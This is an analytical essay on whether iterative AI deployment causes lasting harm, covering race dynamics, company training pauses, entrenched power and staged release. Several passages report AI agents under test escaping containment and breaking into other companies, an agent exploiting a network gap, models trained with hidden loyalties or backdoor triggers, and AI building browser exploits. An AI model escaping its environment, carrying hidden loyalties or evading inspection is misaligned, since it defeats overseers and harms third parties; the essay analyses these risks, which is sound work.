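Epoch then tested whether Firefox was safe from GLM-5.3. Mozilla's fixes appear in public code before the update reaches users, so attackers can use them to locate the flaws. For six Firefox releases, GLM-5.3 turned such fixes into working attacks that needed one click from the victim, at a cost of roughly $1,000 each. Anthropic had already found the same danger with Mythos Preview, which built working attacks from 8 of 18 recent Firefox fixes. Mozilla had used the buffer well to find and repair flaws, but attackers could now exploit the delay in delivering the repairs.

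Ordinary organisations seem to have used the time less well, though they had plenty of warning. The NCSC had earlier forecast that, in the years to 2027, capable open models would probably make attack tools easier to build. In the spring, as The Record reported, the agency told organisations to prepare for a "patch wave", a rush of software updates as AI uncovered hidden flaws. In June the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, warned that they had months to prepare. According to *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026), experts at the start of November had still not seen a rise in exploitation to match the surge in newly discovered flaws. Three weeks later the NCSC reported its marked rise. The two reports are compatible, because the attackers were mostly using old weaknesses that AI now found faster.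 Many organisations were therefore behind on basic security before the buffer opened, and six months was not enough to catch up.

### Whether chip controls can slow the spread

Toner thinks export controls are useless for keeping a small stack of chips out of someone's basement but much more realistic for limiting who can build the largest computing clusters. The United States is now testing a version of this. Since 19 November 2026, it has required a licence for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, November 2026). Before that, Chinese developers could rent chips abroad that they couldn't import.

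The Business Times, citing unnamed sources, reports that Moonshot, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this access entirely. If that happened to all the leading open developers, their lag behind the frontier could grow by several months, giving defenders about that much more time. The effect should begin to show during 2027 in the gap that Epoch and AISI measure, but it will be hard to separate from the effect of the crackdown on distillation, which would slow the same companies.

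Delaying the spread of AI capabilities would not recall any model already published. The International Center for Law & Economics argues that the more important question is whether people can protect AI systems against misuse, since adversaries will eventually get computing power. But chip controls are compatible with protecting AI systems, because they may provide time to do it.

### Time to defend against time to spread

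Both sides need to know how long each dangerous capability takes to spread and how long people take to defend against it. Suppose a new dangerous capability appears at the frontier every four months, and each one reaches open models six months after it appears and can be defended against after 18. Each capability then leaves people exposed for 12 months, and at any moment three are in circulation without a defence. Delaying the spread by six months would halve that number, as would preparing defences six months faster. If new capabilities appeared twice as often and nothing else changed, the number would double to six.

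The answer is likely to differ greatly from one domain to another:

| Capability | Time to spread | Time to defend |
|---|---|---|
| Finding flaws in a major browser | About six months | Weeks to repair them, plus the time before users get the update |
| Breaking into poorly protected organisations | Already widespread by autumn 2026 | The methods are well known, but many organisations have put them off for years |
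| Breaking into a well-protected network | Perhaps until mid-2027, if the cyber lag holds | Unknown |
| Helping a novice make a known pathogen | Unknown, since Epoch's and AISI's cyber estimates don't cover biology | Probably years for new vaccines, less for stockpiles and DNA screening |

The last row is the most worrying for a defender of iterative deployment. In 2025 Toner thought that the buffer for this capability had already opened, because OpenAI had said its models were close to giving novices meaningful help. By mid-2026 CAISI had found that GLM-5.2 refused fewer sensitive biological questions than the American models CAISI compared it with. This finding concerns safeguards and doesn't show that GLM-5.2 could guide a novice through the work. Still, a browser maker can repair hundreds of flaws in a month, while nobody can develop, test and manufacture a new vaccine that quickly, so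 a lag that gives software companies enough time could be far too short for public health.

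## Whether early release started a race that cannot be slowed

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 as a free "research preview". Critics say its popularity persuaded investors and rival companies to build and sell stronger systems as fast as they could, and that this competition now leaves developers less time to make each new system safe. They count this among the permanent harms of early deployment. Even if OpenAI had shut ChatGPT down a week later, its rivals would still have known how many people wanted a chatbot.

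### Google's reaction and the money that followed

Google reacted within weeks. The New York Times reported in December 2022 that its managers had declared a "code red". In January the paper described an internal presentation in which Google planned to "recalibrate" the risk it would accept when releasing AI, and to speed up its reviews of whether products were fair and ethical. Google announced its own chatbot, Bard, on 6 February 2023. A day later Microsoft, which had just agreed to invest billions more in OpenAI, added OpenAI's technology to its search engine, Bing. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, told The Verge he wanted people to know that Microsoft had made Google "dance".

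The January report is the critics' most direct evidence because it describes a company loosening its own checks in response to a rival's release. Google had announced a chatbot called LaMDA in 2021 but had been slow to release it publicly, partly out of concern for its reputation.

Private investment in generative AI also rose nearly eightfold in 2023, to $25.2 billion, while private investment in AI as a whole fell, according to Stanford University's AI Index. Microsoft's deal with OpenAI, reportedly worth $10 billion, may account for much of the rise, so the total may overstate how widely the money spread. The sums have since become far larger. Roughly 40% of the US stock market is now tied to expectations about AI, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). A company or government that slowed AI development would therefore disappoint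 many shareholders.

### Whether the race would have come anyway

The defender's first reply is that ChatGPT revealed very little that rivals didn't know. OpenAI researchers had published evidence in January 2020 that language models improve predictably as developers add computing power and data, and GPT-3 demonstrated this later that year. Google described a much larger model, PaLM, in April 2022. Meta put a model called Galactica online two weeks before ChatGPT and took it down after three days of complaints about false answers. Anthropic had trained the first version of Claude by the spring of 2022.

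But Anthropic chose to use that first Claude for safety research instead of releasing it. A company with a similar product could therefore hold it back, so a popular chatbot wasn't bound to appear that winter. One would probably still have appeared fairly soon, because several companies would have had to show the same restraint to prevent that. Since rivals had the method and some had the product, I estimate that ChatGPT brought the race forward by between a few months and a couple of years.

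How much that matters depends on what people could have done with the extra time. Some safety work involves studying a capable model and would have gone slowly without one. Other work, such as writing laws and training inspectors, could have made progress the whole time.

Supporters of early release also argue that waiting would have led to a larger jump later. If OpenAI had kept its chatbots private until 2025, researchers would still have improved them and chipmakers would still have made faster chips, so the public would have met a far stronger system with no practice on weaker ones. OpenAI said in 2025 that the release was a "Rorschach test", in which people who expected AI to advance in one leap saw a setback for safety and people who expected gradual progress saw a chance to learn.

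This reply assumes that computing power would have grown at much the same rate without ChatGPT. But part of the growth was a response to demand that ChatGPT created, so its release added to the stock of chips that makes a sudden jump possible. The public got more practice, but it also got stronger systems sooner.

### How a race leads teams to cut safety

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman set out the standard model of such a race in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). Several teams compete to be the first to build powerful AI. Each team's skill, c, is drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, μ. The team then chooses how much safety work to do, s, from 0 (none) to 1 (all that is needed). Safety work slows a team down, so the team with the highest c − s finishes first. Its AI then causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

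A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins safely and 0 if anyone causes a disaster. If a rival wins safely, the team gets 1 − e, where e, for enmity, measures how much the team minds losing. At e = 0 it doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's safe success is as bad as a disaster.

A team that trims its safety work slightly is more likely to win, but it is also more likely to cause a disaster if it does. In equilibrium each team cuts safety until a further cut would cost it as much as it gained. Where that point lies depends on n, the number of teams, and on what they know:

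- If no team knows any skill level, even its own, each chooses s = μ/(ne).
- If each team knows only its own skill, it chooses s = c/(1 + e(n−1)).
- If every team knows every skill level, the winner chooses s = Δ/e, where Δ is its lead in skill over the second-best team.

In all three cases s stops at 1. The table shows the chance of disaster these formulas imply when enmity is at its maximum.

| Importance of skill (μ) | Teams | Teams know nothing | Teams know their own skill | Teams know everyone's skill |
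|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 5 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More teams make a disaster more likely in every row of the table. A disaster is also more likely when teams know who is ahead, which surprised Armstrong and his colleagues. When nobody knows, luck decides much of the race, and a little extra caution barely lowers a team's chance of winning. A leading team that can see a rival close behind can be only as cautious as its lead allows.

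Enmity matters as much as the number of teams. With μ = 1 and teams that know nothing, halving e from 1 to 0.5 cuts the chance of disaster from 50% to zero for two teams, and from 80% to 60% for five. If teams know only their own skill, adding a third team even lowers the chance of disaster when e is below about 0.14, because the best of three teams is usually more skilled than the best of two and has less need to cut corners.

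In the model's terms, ChatGPT could have raised the risk by attracting new teams and by showing everyone how far OpenAI had got. But the model describes a single race that ends when somebody wins. Nobody releases a weaker system first, learns from it or sells it to customers who might leave after an accident, so the model leaves out the benefits that supporters claim for iterative deployment. Safety work only slows a team down, and no regulator can impose it. The percentages are useful for comparing races but are not forecasts.

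### Promises that depend on what rivals do

Two changes in company policy look much like what the model predicts. In April 2025 OpenAI revised its *Preparedness Framework*, which sets out how it handles severe risks. The revised framework lets OpenAI lower its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI's reason is that such a release would already have raised the danger to the world, so its own safeguards could do less to reduce it. OpenAI must first confirm the release, announce the change publicly, and judge that the change won't meaningfully add to the overall risk. It must also keep its safeguards stricter than the rival's.

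The last condition prevents OpenAI from becoming the least careful developer. It also lets the least careful developer set the standard OpenAI has to beat, and that standard could be very low.

Anthropic went further in February 2026, when it dropped its unilateral promise, made in 2023, to stop training more capable models if it couldn't make the necessary safeguards ready in time. It argued that if careful developers stopped while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research on the most advanced systems. Time magazine reported that Anthropic would still consider a delay if it judged that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. This resembles the third formula, in which only a team with a lead can be careful.

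Anthropic's argument is reasonable if its rivals would carry on, but every developer can make the same argument about the others. Companies also have commercial reasons to drop a costly promise, and outsiders can't tell how much of the decision was due to competition and how much to convenience.

### Whether countries have to race too

In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that this kind of race is new. They point out that American garment factories, meatpackers and steamboat operators all competed by skimping on safety, because the harm fell on workers and customers. Those races ended once regulators made the companies pay for it. In self-driving cars, caution has been an advantage. Waymo, the most careful of the four companies they compare, leads the field, while Cruise lost its licence after taking a more aggressive approach and Uber had to sell its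 self-driving unit.

They accept that social media went differently. People attribute many bad effects to recommendation systems but struggle to trace a particular harm to a particular product, so companies lose little when they neglect safety. Harm from a race that shortens the time for safety work is even harder to trace, since it appears years later in someone else's system.

They argue that countries need not race to cut safety. If a government lets hospitals adopt unreliable AI, its own patients suffer most, so it has little to gain from lax rules. They compare AI with nuclear power. Countries raced to build nuclear weapons but not to build unsafe reactors, and fear of local accidents held the industry back in many places.

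The comparison works well for hospitals and cars. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that it doesn't cover misuse or military AI, and it also leaves out accidents during development. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that AI agents under test had escaped a closed environment, reached the internet and broken into at least two other companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs. No hospital or government had adopted those agents, and an agent that can reach the internet can do damage in any country. Narayanan and Kapoor also observe that American rhetoric about racing China focuses on building models rather than adopting them. But the critics see the danger in building them, and a government that limits a rival's access to chips is already competing to build them. A country could regulate adoption strictly at home and still race to build the strongest model.

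### OpenAI's two pauses

The break-in at Hugging Face also led to the best evidence that a company can stop. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, OpenAI said it had paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks, both because of the break-in and because early tests suggested that a forthcoming model, Astra, might have reached the "critical" level for cyberattacks. Its largest planned training run stayed on hold after that. OpenAI reported great cost and delay to its research, and estimated that the new monitoring used extra computing power equal to about 20% of that used by the work it monitored.

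Anthropic didn't join in. A few days earlier, it had said that its own safeguards made a pause unnecessary, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Both companies were preparing to go public at the time.

The second pause followed an incident on 20 September. Beijing Business Today's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026) reports that an agent assigned to look up information used a gap in its network restrictions to reach a public chatbot. Automatic monitoring raised an alarm within 15 minutes. On 25 September OpenAI announced that it had stopped training and testing its newest models. It abandoned the training run involved but kept ChatGPT available to the public. Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the company then had teams of agents try to break out of its test environments, fixed the flaws they found, and resumed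 training on 1 October.

During this pause OpenAI also held back a finished product. A company official told the Associated Press that GPT-6.1 Astra, which had become more persistent at completing tasks, "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). This delay is stronger evidence against the critics than the pause, because OpenAI acted before the public had the model, and delaying a product means losing sales as well as research time.

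OpenAI could tolerate the pauses partly because they were short, lasting roughly three weeks in total. On Epoch AI's general index, the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by four months, so even if OpenAI had stopped all progress during both pauses, open developers would have closed only about a sixth of the gap. A ten-month halt would have been more than twice as long as that lead and would have erased it. OpenAI's closed rivals are even closer behind. By 1 December the UK's AI Security Institute was publishing tests of GPT-6.2 Astra, the successor to the delayed model, so the schedule had slipped by weeks.

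Anthropic made smaller changes after similar trouble. It reviewed more than 141,000 cybersecurity test runs and found three cases in which its models had reached outside systems. Beijing Business Today reports that the company then moved about 150 product engineers to security and reliability work and suspended nonessential training. Each company was repairing its own failures, not following the other's pause.

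### What a shared slowdown would need

Many people inside the companies want a slowdown that doesn't depend on one company going first. In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta asked the US government to support international tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. Signatories said that "intense competitive pressure" kept any one company from slowing alone. Anthropic had called in June for a globally coordinated way to pause. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reported in September that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had discussed at a staff meeting a voluntary pause with rival companies, but that agreement might be difficult.

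These appeals suggest that enmity between the companies is well below the maximum in the race model, where a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster and so has no reason to propose stopping together. Lower enmity makes a voluntary pause more plausible, but each company would still have to believe that the others had stopped.

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which French president Emmanuel Macron hosted on 9 November 2026, is the closest thing to an agreement so far. Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments and ten companies as its first signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. A day later, Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) listed nine governments, adding Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. Its list of nine companies no longer included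 Japan's Sakana AI.

Signatory developers promised to disclose their models' capabilities and known risks. They also promised to build mechanisms for shutting models down, even during training and internal use, and to support independent testing "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". Governments promised safe channels for whistleblowers. Signatories will share warnings of serious incidents and work towards common methods of evaluation.

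None of the signatories promised to use the shutdown mechanisms at any particular level of danger. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes that the call sets no shared limits on risk and that the United States, China, Google and Meta didn't sign it, though the US Treasury secretary took part in the discussions. A pause among the signatories would therefore leave at least two of the strongest American developers, and every Chinese one, free to continue.

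The race model also gives a reason for caution about disclosure, because the leaders may cut safety further if companies learn exactly how close their rivals are. But a slowdown depends on checking what others are doing, so the remedy is to pair disclosure with limits that everyone has to observe. The Paris Call includes disclosure but so far lacks such limits.

Public language about the race has changed less than one might expect from the number of declarations. On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed shared safety standards in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, but they also wrote that competition "drives progress" and helps to prevent a concentration of power. Three days later, eight European groups agreed in Paris to work together to "win the AI race", according to Euronews' *Eight European groups agree in Paris to collaborate* (2026).

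So far the pauses look like brief exceptions. OpenAI stopped after failures of its own, for no longer than its lead allowed, and resumed without any agreement from its rivals. These pauses refute the claim that competition always overrides safety, and the decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra shows that a company will sometimes give up sales as well. Neither shows that the race itself can be slowed, which would require at least two leading developers to stop at the same time, under terms that each could check, and for longer than it takes to repair a test environment. ChatGPT's release can't be undone, and the investment and rival companies that followed it would be very hard to remove. But the pace they set can still change, so the harm to safety is less permanent than the race that caused it, provided governments or companies agree on limits before the next critical system arrives.

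## Whether early deployment entrenches power that blocks later correction

Someone has to act on the lessons of a failure. OpenAI repaired its test environments in 2026 because it controlled them and wanted them fixed. When a fix would cost a developer a lot of money, a court, regulator or legislature usually has to require it. Critics of iterative deployment worry that early products will make a few companies so rich, or governments so reliant on them, that nobody will be able to force them to make costly fixes. Power is entrenched, in this sense, when the people who hold it can stop others from limiting it.

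Most harms that raise the risk of catastrophe add danger that better knowledge might outweigh, but entrenched power makes that knowledge less useful. In the earlier calculation, learning removed a fifth of the risk with each generation of AI and lasting damage raised the rest by 20%, so the risk slowly fell. If researchers learn just as much but companies block half of the fixes, learning removes only a tenth of the risk. Each generation then multiplies the risk by 0.9 × 1.2, or 1.08, so it grows.

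### Collingridge's dilemma

The British scholar David Collingridge described the underlying problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). People can easily change a technology while it is new, but they don't yet know enough about its harms to justify doing so. Yet "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow". *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (Genus and Stirling, 2018) reviews his proposals for escaping the dilemma.

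Early deployment helps fill gaps in knowledge because many effects appear only after wide use, as the law review article *Social Control of Technological Risks* explains. But deployment also begins what Collingridge called entrenchment, in which other businesses and habits grow up around a technology until changing it becomes expensive.

Collingridge thought error unavoidable, so he put little faith in better forecasts. He wanted people to choose technologies whose mistakes they could discover quickly and correct cheaply. That meant keeping several options open, preferring low fixed costs, and continuing to monitor a technology long after its introduction. He advised against decisions that people couldn't take in small steps. His warning signs were long lead times, large units, heavy capital spending and dependence on specialised infrastructure. He examined nuclear power and the US space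 shuttle as examples.

A chatbot does well by these standards because its developer can alter it in an afternoon, but the data centres it runs on show every warning sign. Collingridge also noticed that electricity planners who feared shortages would build enough capacity to meet high forecasts of demand. Customers then used the extra supply, which made the forecasts look right. The same could happen with AI if companies build data centres for the demand they expect and then set prices low enough to use up the capacity.

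Collingridge supported trial and error, and to that extent his view favors iterative deployment. But he thought it worked only with "disparate interest groups sharing power, each having a veto", a condition that advocates of iterative deployment seldom state. Genus and Stirling point out that he never explained who should count as an affected group or how weak groups could make powerful ones listen. They also doubt that small steps suit urgent problems such as climate change.

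### How people could lose influence gradually

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that AI could remove Collingridge's condition without anyone intending it. Economies and governments serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because they can't run without people. Workers receive around 60% of US national income, and consumer spending makes up around 70%. A government that needs taxpayers, clerks and soldiers has a reason to educate them and keep them reasonably content.

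The process they describe runs roughly as follows:

1. Companies that hand work to AI outcompete those that don't, so a falling share of income goes to wages.
2. People have relatively less to spend, and businesses pay less attention to what they want.
3. Governments collect more of their tax from AI profits and less from workers. AI also replaces the officials and soldiers who might have refused a bad order.
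4. Companies use their growing wealth to influence laws and public opinion, which speeds up the earlier steps.
5. People end up unable to command resources or change what happens to them, perhaps even to secure food and land.

People could lose their share of control without any AI system disobeying anyone, and they might even grow richer for a time as it happens. Remedies can also move the problem elsewhere. If the state supports everyone who has lost a wage, citizens come to depend on the state just as it stops depending on them. Kulveit and colleagues compare such a state to governments that are funded by oil revenue and can ignore their citizens.

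Norway is a counterexample. It was already an established democracy when it found large oil fields in 1969, and it remains one. This suggests that strong institutions can survive a government's new source of money if they are in place first. But oil did not replace Norway's civil servants or police, so the country faced only part of what Kulveit and colleagues describe.

People may also resist. Jedlička criticises Kasirzadeh's account of accumulating harms for leaving out resistance, and also objects that both her account and this scenario assume uninterrupted progress in AI. Kulveit and colleagues think people can still intervene, but worry that each company or country that holds back will lose ground to one that doesn't, and that AI may make coordination harder.

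Another objection is that AI systems that do what their users want could help those users defend their interests. Kulveit and colleagues reply that even if every system followed its instructions, competition could still lead to a society nobody chose. Competition already produces outcomes nobody chose in many markets, but people sometimes agree to restrain it, and AI might make such agreements easier to negotiate and check. Kulveit and colleagues themselves suggest developing AI delegates to represent people's interests.

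### How a small group could seize control

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar (2025) describe a faster, deliberate route to entrenched power in *AI-Enabled Coups*. Coups have always needed many people to cooperate, but AI systems that replace soldiers and officials might not refuse orders. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners tried to overthrow Mikhail Gorbachev and failed within three days, partly because special forces would not storm the Russian parliament building.

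Davidson and his colleagues identify three ways AI could help one person or a small group seize power. A head of government could replace staff with AI systems that obey only that person. The leaders of an AI company could build a secret loyalty into its AI, so that military systems pass every inspection and later act on the leaders' orders. Or a few people could keep the strongest AI to themselves and use its skill in strategy, hacking and weapons design to gain power until nobody could stop them. They recommend that developers train AI to refuse to help with coups and let outsiders inspect it for hidden loyalties, and that governments buy critical systems from several suppliers.

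The main reason for doubt is that the plot requires AI strong enough to replace an army, which a system that only drafts memos can't do. Rival companies and foreign governments would probably have strong AI too, and plotters would need to hide their work from colleagues. Coups are also extremely rare in rich, long-established democracies, although Davidson and his colleagues would answer that this rarity depends on plotters needing human cooperation, which AI could make unnecessary.

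Both accounts end with AI far more capable than what developers first released, but some of the steps towards those endings don't require strong AI.

| Step | Account | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Developers use money to influence regulation | Gradual disempowerment | A product or prospect that attracts investors |
| People stop learning skills they expect AI to replace | Gradual disempowerment | Only the expectation |
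| Government offices come to rely on one or two suppliers | Both | Useful office software |
| Someone trains a hidden loyalty into a model | Coups | Possible in weak models, but dangerous only if the model controls something important |
| AI does most paid work | Gradual disempowerment | Roughly human ability across most jobs |
| Leaders replace soldiers and officials | Coups | Reliable AI that can do those jobs |
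| A few people overpower everyone else | Coups | AI well beyond human experts |

In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic tested a weak version of the hidden loyalty. They trained language models to write safe code when told the year was 2023 and to insert flaws when told it was 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour.

Early public release matters much more to the gradual account than to the coup account. Revenue, customers and dependence come from deployment, but a company could prepare a coup with a system it never released. Keeping a powerful system private might help the plotters, because fewer outsiders would know what it could do.

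### Whether correction still works in 2026

AI developers are spending much more on lobbying in Washington. OpenAI nearly doubled its federal lobbying to $2.22 million in the first half of 2026, Anthropic nearly tripled its own to $3.53 million, and Google spent about $6.5 million, according to digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, which cites the Financial Times. POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) reported that spending rose again in the third quarter as the prospect of regulation grew. Meta alone spent $5.9 million that quarter, according to Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026).

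Election spending was far larger. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) counts more than $180 million in donations from AI developers, executives and investors before the midterm elections. The money went to super PACs, which can spend unlimited amounts on elections, and to groups that don't name their donors.

The donors disagreed about regulation. Leading the Future, the biggest network of AI super PACs, wants light regulation and a national rulebook that overrides state laws. Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz each gave it $25 million. Anthropic backs a rival network, Public First, which wants stronger safeguards. Andreessen and Horowitz were wealthy long before ChatGPT, so early deployment did more to give them a reason to spend than to give them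 the money.

The two networks fought hardest over Alex Bores, a New York legislator who co-wrote the state's RAISE Act on AI safety and ran for Congress. Sledge (2026) calculated in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that they spent $21.3 million of their $50.7 million in primary spending on his race. Bores lost, even though his AI industry supporters outspent his AI industry opponents. The winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety.

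The AI industry did badly in the November elections. Leading the Future's affiliates spent $4.8 million on a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, who lost to a Democrat who had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline". On the same day, voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures. Democrats won control of Congress, partly because of anger about data centres, according to *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026). The AI networks had mostly avoided close contests. Sledge found that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races by late October. OpenAI's Sam Altman said that month that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

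These results count against the claim that AI companies already have entrenched power, but they are a narrow test. Voters can see a data centre and the land it takes up more easily than a weakness in a model's safety training, and no candidate lost because of such a weakness. Spending may also influence politicians who never become targets. White (2026) argues in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* that the cryptocurrency industry's hold on Congress rested largely on lawmakers' fear of its money, and thinks its losses have reduced that fear.

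Legislatures have acted too. In September 2025, California passed a law that requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. New York enacted the RAISE Act that December. The US Senate voted 99–1 in July 2025 to drop a proposed ban on state AI regulation, but in December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state laws in court. The privacy group EPIC has contested every federal attempt to override these laws since then, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

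Congress may still weaken the states' power to regulate AI. In June 2026, a Republican and a Democrat proposed suspending state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), and a safety group complained that the plan did too little about advanced AI. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, thinks the midterms could bring a national standard and tougher oversight without ending the patchwork of state rules. A national standard would help only if it were at least as strict as the state laws it replaced, or left them in force. Trump can veto bills until January 2029.

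Courts have made AI companies pay. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to a $1.5 billion settlement with authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. The settlement was more than 400 times what Anthropic spent on lobbying in the first half of 2026. Anthropic had to destroy the pirated files but didn't have to withdraw any model. Companies can respond to defeat in court by seeking friendlier laws. Eleven technology companies and their trade associations spent $20 million on lobbying in the first three months of 2026, after the industry lost major lawsuits, according to Issue One's *Reeling From Major Lawsuit Losses, Big Tech Injects Huge Sums* (2026).

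Voters and courts can still penalize AI companies. But no government has yet forced a leading developer to stop training or withdraw a profitable model over the risk of catastrophe, so nobody knows whether one could.

### How the lead industry delayed correction

Leaded petrol shows that an industry can delay correction for decades by dominating the evidence, without winning elections. General Motors engineers found in 1921 that adding tetraethyl lead to petrol stopped engines from knocking, and the fuel went on sale in 1923. Doctors already knew that lead was poisonous. Five workers at a New Jersey refinery died after exposure to the additive in October 1924, and its makers suspended sales in 1925. A committee appointed by the US surgeon general reported in January 1926 that it found no good grounds for a ban but called for more research.

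Sales resumed, and the industry paid for most of the research over the next four decades. The leading expert, Robert Kehoe, was also medical director of the Ethyl Corporation, which sold the additive. He maintained that the body could cope with lead below a certain level. Genus and Stirling describe how his findings led to a safety limit that turned out to be wrong, and note that the "Kehoe problem" now refers to the domination of a field by a few experts.

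The challenge came from someone outside the field, the geochemist Clair Patterson, who had run into lead contamination while measuring the age of the Earth. He argued in 1965 that Americans carried about 100 times the natural amount of lead. The US Environmental Protection Agency limited lead in petrol in 1973. Ethyl sued, but an appeals court upheld the rules in 1976. By then carmakers had stopped supporting leaded petrol, because lead ruined the catalytic converters they were fitting to new cars. The average American's blood lead fell by 78% between the late 1970s and about 1990. The United States banned leaded petrol for road vehicles in 1996, and Algeria, the last country to sell it, stopped in 2021.

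Michael McFarland, Matt Hauer and Aaron Reuben estimated in 2022 that childhood lead exposure, largely from petrol, had lowered the IQs of Americans alive in 2015 by a total of about 824 million points, an average of 2.6 each. The UN Environment Programme estimates that ending leaded petrol prevents more than 1.2 million early deaths a year and saves the world economy over $2.4 trillion annually.

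Defenders of iterative deployment can point out that leaded gasoline was eventually phased out. That took an independent scientist, a regulator willing to go to court, and a rival industry that wanted the change. AI companies also face far more outside scrutiny than Ethyl did in the 1930s. But lead's toxicity stayed the same from 1923 to 1996, whereas AI systems would keep changing during a delay. If a new generation arrived every six months, a five-year delay would span ten generations.

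### Why the remedies conflict

Limiting access to powerful AI keeps it away from criminals but gives the few who hold it the exclusive advantage that Davidson and his colleagues fear. For example, when Anthropic gave selected defenders early access to Mythos Preview, a private company decided who got protection first. Publishing model weights reduces the holders' advantage but also helps criminals.

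Collingridge's preference for decisions that people can reverse seems to favour restricting access, since a government can allow publication later but can't undo publication. This reasoning holds only if an outsider can order those with access to share it. If exclusive access makes them strong enough to refuse, the restriction becomes permanent too. Anyone who proposes limiting access for safety should therefore say who could end the limits, and how.

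Publishing a model's weights also spreads power less evenly than it seems to. A company with 100,000 advanced chips can run far more copies of the model than a university with 100. Open weights free the university from depending on the company's service but don't make the two equally powerful.

Davidson and his colleagues suggest giving several parties access to the strongest systems without publishing the weights. Courts, legislatures and independent safety testers, for example, could use models on the developer's servers. If ten institutions each held their own copy, and each copy had a 2% chance of leaking every year, the annual chance of at least one leak would be about 18%. Hosted access avoids most of that risk, but the developer could cut off an institution that was investigating it, so the right to use the model would need legal protection.

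The conflict is also sharper for some abilities than others. To hold their government to account, citizens need AI that can read a thousand-page contract or find errors in an official budget. They don't need help making a virus, so restricting AI's ability to give that help takes little power from them. Hacking is the hardest case because the skill that lets an independent tester find a hidden loyalty in a military system could also let a criminal break into it.

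## Whether the same lessons can be learned from limited release

Defenders of iterative deployment accept some permanent harm because they think people can't learn to make AI safe without it. But if developers can learn as much from access they can later withdraw, then learning doesn't require permanent harm, and a release that does lasting damage needs some other justification. Defenders could still deploy iteratively, but would have to do so more narrowly. If some lessons come only from wide or irreversible use, critics have to accept that their proposal would give up those lessons. The economic models can't settle this, since Gans assumes that people learn through use and Acemoglu and Lensman assume that they learn as time passes. Developers' records since 2019 are better evidence.

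### From internal use to open weights

In a staged release, a developer releases a model first to its own staff, then to selected outsiders, then to the public. Some developers then publish the weights.

| Who has access | What the developer can learn | What it can undo |
|---|---|---|
| Its own staff | How the model behaves on long, real tasks | Access, but not anything the model has already sent outside |
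| Selected partners | What specialists can do with the model, and whether it helps defenders | Access, but not what the partners now know |
| The public, through a hosted model | How strangers misuse it, and what ordinary people come to rely on it for | Access and safeguards, at a rising cost to customers |
| Anyone, through open weights | How people modify it, and what independent researchers find inside it | Nothing, except by withholding the next model |

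The variety of users matters more than their number. Suppose a model does something dangerous once in every 100,000 tasks. A developer needs about 300,000 tasks to have a 95% chance of seeing it happen, and 3,000 employees who each give the model 20 tasks a day will complete that many in five days. But employees are not a random sample of the public, so a fault that appears only when a lonely teenager asks for advice, or when a thief spends a week trying to get round the safeguards, may never turn up inside the company. Wider access helps mainly by bringing in different kinds of people, and developers can get some of that variety without it, for example by hiring testers to behave like thieves.

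Mowshowitz thinks a developer can responsibly move much faster with a hosted model than with an open one.

### GPT-2 and the burden of proof

OpenAI tried a staged release in 2019 with GPT-2, a language model that could write several coherent paragraphs. In February it published a small version and withheld the full one because it feared malicious use. It published larger versions in May and August and the complete model in November. Nolan (2025) recounts in *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history* that many academic researchers thought the fears were overblown and some suspected a publicity stunt.

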